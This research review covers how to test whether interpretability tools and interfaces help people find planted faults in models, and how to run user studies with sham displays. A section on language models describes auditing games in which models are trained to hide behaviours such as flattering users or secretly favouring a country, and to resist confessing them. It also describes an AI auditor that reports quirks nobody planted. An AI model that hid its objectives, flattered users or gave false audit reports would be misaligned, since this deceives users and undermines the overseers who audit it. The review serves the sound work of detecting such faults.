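Many planted faults are spurious correlations, patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but have no real connection with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They created a similar fault in a model that estimates a child's age group from a hand X-ray. Before training, they pasted a tag onto every image from the group who had not reached puberty.

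A model may not learn the fault from the altered images, so the researchers also checked its behaviour:

spurious score = P(model chooses the tagged class with the tag | it chose another class without the tag)

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays moved 180 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score would be 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class they tested.

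The exercise needs sound models too, because someone who distrusts every model will reject all the faulty ones without learning anything from the interface. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two early designs that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016. In one, people saw a faulty model's predictions with or without explanations, then tried to identify the wrong reasons behind them and said whether they would trust the model. In the other, people saw explanations of two models that performed about equally well, only one of which had a fault, and chose the model they preferred.

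### Rejecting a faulty model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted, and maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

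Besides a sound model, the researchers tested one trained on random labels and one whose last layer they had reset. They also showed people a sound model's predictions for breeds that were not in its training data. In all three cases, participants rejected the models mainly because the predicted breeds were often wrong, which someone who knows the breeds can see without a map.

The last fault was harder to spot. The researchers had replaced the backgrounds of the training photographs so that each breed always had the same one, such as a highway for pugs and a blue sky for Chihuahuas. Participants saw photographs with the same backgrounds, so the model's predictions were probably mostly right. The table gives the average ratings for each kind of map.

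| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify faulty models from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. The results for the other faults fit this conclusion, but the ratings for the background fault are more mixed. People rated the faulty model about 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one with Gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher than the sound one with Integrated Gradients maps. For all three kinds of map, most participants said the highlighting was not where they expected, but some of them still recommended the model.

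The study describes no group that saw only the photographs and predictions, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed. A dog in front of a waterfall or on a running track can look odd, which alone might have made people suspicious. The researchers also note that people may rely less on a model's predictions when they know little about the subject and cannot easily tell which predictions are wrong.

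### Faults that nobody mentioned

The 2022 experiment added a control group without explanations and tested whether people could find a fault when they did not know what to look for. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious signals. About half of the 200 had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5.

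Participants gave some ratings after seeing SmoothGrad maps and others after seeing results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as floppy ears. A third method, influence functions, picks out the training images that most affected the model's error on a given photograph. The table shows the median ratings.

| | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
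|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV worked for people who had. That conclusion depends on what counts as rejecting a model. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw any of the explanations rated the faulty model significantly lower than the control group did, so the explanations raised doubts. But a tester who chooses the middle of the scale has not clearly advised against selling the model.

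The warning may have made TCAV users more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Their median ratings of the sound and faulty models both fell by one point, so the gap stayed the same. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement. Influence functions seem to have made people less willing to recommend either model.

The maps themselves may be part of the problem. In a separate test without participants, the researchers added a tag to photographs and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for faulty dog-breed classifiers, depending on the method, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for sound classifiers, which did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

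TCAV produced fewer false alarms, but someone has to choose the concepts it tests. An engineer who doesn't think to test for a hospital tag will see only the scores for ordinary concepts, which looked much the same for faulty and sound models. The other two methods also require an image that contains the tag, and a user who does not suspect the tag may never choose one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal spurious correlations that users do not know about. It proposes scoring explanations by comparing those from faulty models with those from sound ones. A high score would show that an explanation contains evidence of the fault, but people might still overlook it, as some of the testers seem to have done with the backgrounds.

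### Recognizing a planted trigger

Another kind of planted fault is a trojan, a trigger that makes a model give a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects. To plant one of these, the researchers relabelled some training photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

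They then tested nine tools that generate or select images likely to produce a chosen wrong answer. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people saw ten of its images per trojan and chose which of eight options the images most resembled. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

| Tool | What people saw | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
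| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Patches from an image generator, adjusted to fool the classifier | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Pieces of real photographs that affect the classifier much as those patches do | Among the best |
| Feature visualization of the output unit, CPPN version | Images that strongly activate the unit for the wrong answer | Among the best |
| Feature visualization of inner units, CPPN version | Images that strongly activate units linked to the wrong answer | In between |
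| Adversarial patch | Patches that the program adjusted pixel by pixel | In between |
| Feature visualization, Fourier version (output and inner units) | The same kinds of image, built up from wave patterns | Among the worst |
| TABOR | A reconstruction of the trigger by a method for detecting trojans | Among the worst |

The best method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time, according to a report on a later competition. The group that saw all the images did best overall, though not significantly better than the groups with the best single tools. None of the tools helped people identify the visual styles.

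TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, but people had to choose an answer, and the noise may have looked more like the correct one than the others. Casper and colleagues suspect that this kind of luck inflated some of the scores for visual styles.

Images of the classifier's inner units were less useful than images of its output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units usually work together to recognize a trigger, so images of individual units contain many distracting details. Someone could therefore study a few units carefully and still miss a serious fault in the model.

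The researchers also tested 16 feature attribution methods, without participants, on images that contained a patch. Only Occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes, consistently located the patch better than a simple program that traces the edges in a picture. In practice, a user would also need an image that contains the trigger, and finding one is often the main difficulty.

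A correct answer in this test shows that a person recognized an object in a strange picture, which they can do without knowing how the classifier works or even what a classifier is. They may still predict the classifier's outputs badly. The fork trigger worked on only 30.8% of images, so a person who expected the classifier to label every photograph with a fork "cicada" would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The same kind of prediction would nearly always be right for the smiley emoji, which worked on 95.8% of images.

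### Experts and secret triggers

The researchers had also planted four secret triggers, which became part of a public competition. Entrants could use any method to work out which object made the classifier output "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" or "punching bag". *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Of the five entries, two identified all four objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. This shows that specialists can find some planted faults with interpretability tools. But most entrants used tools they had developed themselves, and the results do not separate the quality of a tool from the skill of its user. Five entries are also too few to estimate how often other specialists would succeed.

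Both entries with perfect scores compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, lists words for concepts that affect an answer, and he kept those that mattered more to the faulty classifier than to the clean one. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two classifiers' predictions. Someone investigating a natural fault may not have a clean version of the model or know which answer the fault affects.

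In another part of the competition, entrants produced images or captions for the original 12 trojans, and the organizers tested these on 100 people. Yun and colleagues' images set a new record. Across the 2023 study and the competition, people identified every patch and object using at least one method, but they still had trouble identifying the visual styles. Either the tools do not capture styles well, or people without special training cannot recognize a style from the results.

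Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than natural faults because training tends to link a trigger very strongly to its wrong answer. They also chose objects that the general public would easily recognize. A natural fault might depend on a combination of textures that has no name and is hard to describe in a multiple-choice question. However, a tool that does badly on 12 planted triggers may still be useful for other faults.

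### Hidden behaviour in language models

For language models, researchers call this kind of exercise an auditing game. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual version, in which researchers train a model to hide a quirk and measure how much a tool helps an AI agent uncover it. The paper cites *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, as one example of earlier work.

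Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was further trained to make it less likely to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator, questioning each model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

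| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose opening words the agent chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another language model helped by writing many varied prompts. Only the last row involves the model's internals. Other tools that use internals sometimes helped, but sparse autoencoders and logit lens, the method that PatchLens displays, helped little.

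These figures describe what one AI agent could do, and a person might use the same tools better or worse. The agent sometimes had useful evidence but did not turn it into a correct guess. An experiment with people could test whether they have the same difficulty.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how hard it is to find. Half of the models learned it from documents describing the behaviour, and half from conversations demonstrating it. With continuations of raw text, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two sets of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. An exercise that used just one training method could make the same tool look excellent or poor, depending on the method. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted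 behaviours also help with those that arise naturally.

An investigator can also find only part of a fault, or report one that does not exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's replies and described its hidden quirk without knowing what the researchers had planted. It typically noticed that one model advocated animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. When the auditor examined an ordinary Llama model under instructions not to deny having a goal, it correctly reported no quirk in only 8% of attempts. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. In the remaining attempts it reported a quirk that nobody had planted. If the exercise had included only models with planted quirks, the auditor would have seemed more reliable than it was.

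## How to test whether an interface gives people correct beliefs

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what users should find, but most interfaces are for models without planted faults. Researchers can still test such an interface on non-specialists by comparing what people believe about the model with how it behaves. They also need a sham display to find out whether the information on the screen made the difference. Suppose a company shows a sycophancy score from 0 to 100 beside its chatbot's replies and wants to know whether customers learn anything true from it.

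### The belief and the reference answer

The researchers first write down the belief that the interface should produce. It should be specific enough to test, such as "When a user objects to a correct answer, this chatbot is more likely to abandon it if the sycophancy score is high than if it is low." This belief concerns one chatbot, one situation and one kind of behaviour, and it could turn out to be false. "Users understand how sycophantic the chatbot is" is too vague to mark right or wrong.

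*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) notes that assessing a person's mental model, or working picture of a system, usually requires questions tailored to the circumstances. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, found that few studies looked at mental models directly, and those that did used self-reports or interviews after the experiment. Some used knowledge tests as a substitute.

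The reference answer has to come from a source other than the display. In the example, the researchers could write conversations in which a user asks a factual question, the chatbot answers correctly and the user objects. Because the chatbot's replies vary, they would have it respond 20 times to each objection and count how often it abandons the correct answer. The people counting should not see the scores. This method avoids the main weakness of the MIT trials, in which the charts and the reference answers came from the same trait scores.

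Researchers can use the same data to estimate how much the display could teach anyone. Suppose they choose conversations so that in half of them the chatbot usually gives in, and they find that the best simple rule, predicting that it will give in whenever the score is above 50, is right 72% of the time. A person who relied on the score alone could hardly do better. If no such rule beat 50%, the score would be of little use for predicting this behaviour, and the researchers would know that before recruiting any participants.

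### Building a sham display

The researchers then randomly assign people to three groups. One sees the real scores, one sees a sham interface, and one reads the conversations with no scores.

Researchers can make a simple sham by showing each conversation with the scores from a different one. The display looks the same and its numbers rise and fall believably, but they are unrelated to the chatbot's next reply. Random numbers would be less convincing, because a score that jumped from 5 to 90 and back might make people suspicious. Reversing the real scores would not work, because they would still carry information about the chatbot that an attentive person could learn to use. Whatever the method, researchers should check that the sham scores do not predict the replies.

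After the test, researchers should ask participants whether they believed the scores. Researchers should also tell the sham group the truth, as its members may otherwise leave with false beliefs about a product they use.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) suggests a related comparison, between people's performance with a system's explanations and their performance when the explanations are "somehow hobbled". A hobbled explanation may look worse as well as carry less information, so its appearance could affect people's performance. The sham maps in the experiment with huskies and wolves were a better control, because they highlighted plausible parts of each photograph without using the classifier.

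### Four kinds of question

A person can read the score correctly and still be wrong about the chatbot, so the test needs separate questions for each.

| Type of question | Sample item | Where the reference answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the display | Was the sycophancy score higher after the user's second message or after the third? | The display that the participant saw |
| Predicting unseen behaviour | The user has just objected to a correct answer. Will the chatbot give the answer up? | The chatbot's replies |
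| Predicting the effect of an internal change | Researchers weaken the activity that the score measures. Will the chatbot give up correct answers more often, less often or about as often as before? | The chatbot's replies after the change |
| Saying what the display does not show | The score is 15. Can you conclude that the chatbot's last answer was true? | How the researchers calculated and checked the score |

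The researchers score the sham group's answers to the reading questions against the numbers in the sham display. This checks whether the real and sham displays are equally easy to read. The group without a display skips these questions.

For the behaviour questions, participants see a new conversation up to the user's objection. Those with a display also see the score at that point. The program calculates it before the chatbot replies, so it can be a useful clue without revealing the answer.

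The choice of conversations can change the result considerably. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that people's accuracy varied widely with the type of follow-up question, and argues that researchers should treat the design of these questions as part of the evaluation. For the sycophancy test, researchers could vary the subject and the tone of the objection, and decide on the mix before collecting any data.

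The name of the score gives away some answers to the questions about internal changes. People told that researchers have weakened "sycophancy" will probably guess that the chatbot gives in less often. Some questions should therefore have answers that are harder to guess. For example, one could ask whether the chatbot would also become slower to accept a correction when the user is right. The group without a display should answer these questions too, to show how much people can guess from the name alone.

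The last type identifies people who read too much into the display. They may wrongly conclude that a score of 15 means the chatbot flatters users in 15% of its replies, or that any mistake it makes is an attempt to please someone. If the right response were always "no, you cannot conclude that", a cautious person who had learned nothing would get full marks. The researchers should therefore include some conclusions that their data do support, such as that the chatbot is less likely to give in at a score of 15 than at 80.

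### Probabilities, reasons and a later retest

Participants should answer the behaviour questions with a probability from 0% to 100%. An answer of 80% shows both that the person expects the chatbot to give in and how sure they are, so researchers can calculate a Brier score as well as accuracy.

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an updated version of Hoffman and colleagues' paper, recommends adding a confidence rating to prediction tasks and having people explain their predictions in their own words. These written explanations can reveal when someone predicts correctly for the wrong reason. For example, someone might correctly predict that the chatbot won't give in at a score of 15, but wrongly believe that the score means a 15% chance of giving in.

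*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a more flexible method, a dialogue in which the machine questions the person to check their understanding. The machine could follow up on a strange answer immediately. But people would get different questions, which makes groups harder to compare, so the method may be more useful for trying out a test than for the main trial.

About a week later, participants should take the test again with new conversations. Half the participants can start with each set of questions, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets doesn't skew the comparison. In the second test, the display should appear for only half the questions. People who do better only when they can see the real scores have learned to use a tool. Those who also do better without the scores have learned something about how the chatbot behaves, such as which kinds of objection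 it tends to give in to.

Some participants will not come back, and if more drop out of one group than another, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Researchers therefore need to report how many people dropped out of each group.

### Reading the results of three groups

Suppose the first test produces these results:

| Correct answers | Real display | Sham display | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
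| Reading the display | 90% | 90% | – |
| Predicting new behaviour | 64% | 55% | 54% |

A study that tested only whether people could read the displays would have rated both a success, although one showed meaningless numbers. A study with no sham group would have attributed the full ten-point gap between 64% and 54% to the scores. Having any display seems to account for one of those points, perhaps because it made people read the conversations more carefully. The other nine points, the difference between the real and sham displays, come from the information shown.

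The group without a display is also necessary, because false scores can make people do worse than they would with no display. The table below lists the result above, followed by two others the researchers might have obtained.

| Real | Sham | None | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 55% | 54% | The real scores helped |
| 64% | 63% | 54% | Having a display helped, whatever it showed |
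| 54% | 45% | 54% | The sham misled people, and the real scores were no better than nothing |

The real display also outperforms the sham by nine points in the third row, but a company would have no reason to release it.

Even in the first row, some of the nine points could come from the sham's false numbers lowering accuracy. If having a display raised accuracy by five points and the false numbers lowered it by four, the sham group would also be one point above the group without a display. A study with only these three groups cannot separate the two effects. The written reasons might help by showing how many people in the sham group relied on the scores.

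People who saw the real scores also left some of the available information unused, since the simple rule was right 72% of the time. They gained nine of the 17 points between the sham group's result and the rule's. A clearer display or better instructions might close some of the remaining gap, but changing the screen's design can't make the score itself more accurate.

### How many participants the test needs

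The number of people depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to be able to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The reported *d* for the main measure in the second MIT trial was 0.36, which gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.13, or about 120 people per group. The sycophancy test has three groups, so it would need about 360 people. If a quarter of the recruits were likely to miss the retest, the researchers would need to recruit about 480.

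That trial's charts showed the scores used to judge people's ratings, so the effect on predictions of behaviour may be smaller. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group.

A study can use fewer people if it asks each person more questions. With only four yes-or-no questions each, people's scores would have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points from luck, even if everyone were equally good at the task. A nine-point difference is then a *d* of 0.36. With 16 questions, luck contributes only about 12 points. If people's real ability also varies by about 10 points, the overall standard deviation is about 16. The same nine-point difference is then a *d* of 0.57, and 50 people per group are enough. The questions should cover many different conversations, because even a large group's answers about the same four conversations are good evidence only about those four.

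With 120 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference runs from about 3 to 15 points. The one-point difference between the sham and no display has an interval from about −5 to 7 points. The trial would therefore be good evidence that the real scores helped, but it would not show whether merely having a display makes a difference.

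Many existing studies are much smaller. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong and colleagues' survey of 97 papers with user studies, found that just over 55% of the studies showed each person only one condition. Such studies usually had at least 30 participants in total, and the largest had more than 1,000. With two groups of 15, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. About 30% of the studies had the same people go through every condition, which is common when participants must be experts, such as doctors. This design would not suit the sycophancy test well, because someone who had used the real scores might notice that the sham ones were worse.

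### What existing instruments measure

The scales that Hoffman and colleagues published are easy to reuse, but they measure how well people feel they understand. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, people rate statements about an explanation, such as that it has enough detail or seems complete. To test whether an early version could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues had eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

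The bad explanations in that check were sparse and included mistakes and irrelevant details. A sham display can look as complete as a real one, so the check does not show that the scale would distinguish the two. *Measures for explainable AI* itself warns that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is flawed.

Le and colleagues used this scale, along with Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale and prediction task, to study explanations of a model's confidence. Their control group did not fill in the satisfaction scale because it had no explanation to rate. A sham group could have filled it in, and equally high ratings there would have meant that satisfaction did not depend on whether the information was true.

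*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. Researchers could test an interface's scores with two chatbots, one that seldom gives in to users and one that often does. Useful scores should raise trust in the first and lower it in the second. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust several times during a trial, because it can change quickly after a surprising mistake.

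Their list of ways to draw out a person's mental model is more useful for testing beliefs. Think-aloud sessions produce rich information but take a long time to analyse. A "glitch detector" task, in which people look for errors in an explanation, can expose a mistaken belief, but someone has to put the errors in. Prediction tasks are quick, but researchers need a clear reason for the cases they choose.

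Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method, because different methods can give conflicting results. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. In another, people ran a simulated factory process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

One proposal is to give the slower tasks to only 10 or 12 people. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. A group that size is good for discovering misconceptions, but it is too small to justify dropping the slower tasks. With 12 people, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation from almost zero to nearly 0.9.

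Speith and colleagues instead define understanding by what a person can do. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts their definition, under which someone understands a thing if they have at least one of the abilities that go with understanding it. These abilities range from recognizing what a piece of information means, through assessing, predicting, intervening and explaining, to designing the system. This makes it easier to write test questions about understanding. But because one ability is enough, a loose reading of the definition would credit people with understanding even if they could only read the display, like the sham group. Researchers therefore have to state which ability they are testing and whether it concerns the display or the model.

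Rong and colleagues' survey is a better source of question formats. Of the 97 papers it covers, 22 measured how well people felt they understood the model, 25 tested their understanding with a task, and eight tested whether they understood the explanation itself. Some did more than one of these. Explanations generally made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did on the tasks.

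The table matches the four types of question with the nearest equivalent in each of these works.

| Type of question | Hoffman's methods | Speith's abilities | Rong's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the display | None specific to it | Recognizing | Understanding the explanation itself |
| Predicting unseen behaviour | Prediction task | Predicting | Predicting outputs, or predicting when the model will be wrong |
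| Predicting the effect of an internal change | Follow-up questions about counterfactuals | Predicting and intervening | Predicting the effect of a change to the input |
| Saying what the display does not show | Finding errors in an explanation | Assessing | None specific to it |

The common tasks in the survey involve changing a model's input or identifying which parts of the input it uses. They suit feature attribution but would need adapting for a trait score, which is meant to describe something inside the model. The survey first appeared in 2022, before most user studies of chatbots.

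### Language models in place of participants

Trials with hundreds of people are expensive, but the evidence so far suggests that language models are poor substitutes for human participants. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a language model's predictions of GPT-4's answers matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

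Testing an interface on a stand-in could still give the right result if the stand-in disagreed with people on individual questions but reproduced the difference between groups. The language models in this study did not reproduce that difference either. Self-explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15, while people gained only two. The comparison is inexact because the language models answered more questions than people did and could decline to guess. But a designer who tested only the language models would have expected a large benefit that people did not get.

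A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for human participants, because a good stand-in has to make the mistakes that people make. The stronger model gained less from explanations because it already predicted well without them, and a model that predicted perfectly would gain nothing from a display that people found useful. Newer models may be better at imitating laypeople when told to, but researchers would have to compare their results with those of real participants.

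The explanations also changed how the language models made their predictions. Without explanations, the models tended to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. When that answer was wrong, explanations made them 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict this on follow-up questions written by other language models. If explanations do not change people's strategy in the same way, a simulated trial could give a misleading result even when its overall accuracy looks realistic.

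Language models can still help to prepare a trial. If a model can predict nearly all of the chatbot's replies from the conversations alone, the questions may be too easy for any display to make a difference. If it can predict them from the display alone, the display may reveal the answers. A model could also flag ambiguous wording. But it would be poor at predicting how many customers will misread a score of 15 as 15% of replies, because that depends on what those customers know and how carefully they look.

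### Beliefs with no agreed reference answer

The hardest beliefs to grade are those about a model's internals that experts cannot settle either. Suppose that after watching the score rise, one participant believes that the chatbot agrees with the user even though the correct answer is still present somewhere in its activations. Another believes that the user's objection has replaced that answer. Both would predict the same reply, so researchers cannot tell from the chatbot's behaviour who is right. They cannot tell from the score either, because it is a single number.

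Researchers can answer part of the question by intervening on the model to test whether the activity behind the score affects the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot gives up its correct answer in 40% of test conversations, and this falls to 15% when researchers weaken the activity along the score's direction. As a control, they weaken a randomly chosen direction by the same amount, and the rate falls only to 38%. The 23-point gap between the two results is good evidence that the score's direction in particular matters, so participants who predicted "less often" were right. Without the control, researchers couldn't rule out general damage to the model as the cause of the drop. They should also read the replies, because a chatbot that produces nonsense would rarely concede anything.

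Researchers could test whether the chatbot still represents the correct answer after the objection by training a probe to read it from the activations just before the chatbot gives in. If the probe succeeds on new conversations, the information is still there, but the model may not be using it. They could then use activation patching to copy activations from before the objection to a point after it. If the chatbot returns to its correct answer, the copied activations are enough to restore it. That would not prove that the answer had been present all along, since the researchers would have put it back.

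Other results are ambiguous. If blocking one part of a model changes nothing, another part may have taken over its function, so the blocked part may still matter in ordinary use. If strengthening a direction has a large effect, the researchers may have pushed the model into a state that never occurs in a normal conversation. Researchers can reduce this second problem by trying several strengths and staying within the range of activity seen in real conversations.

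Interventions also cannot fully determine what to call a direction. One that makes the chatbot give in might represent a tendency to please or uncertainty. If it represents uncertainty, weakening it should also make the chatbot sound more certain of answers that nobody has challenged, which we wouldn't expect if it represents a tendency to please. Researchers can use such tests to rule out some names, but they can't choose between names that lead to the same predictions in every test.

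Researchers can break a disputed belief into predictions about interventions and score each one. They should not score any part of the belief that these predictions don't cover, but they can still ask people how likely they think it is. Suppose people without a display are 50% sure that the correct answer survives the objection, while people who see either the real display or a sham one with meaningless numbers are 80% sure. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but since the meaningless numbers had the same effect, the added confidence did not come from information about the model in the real scores.
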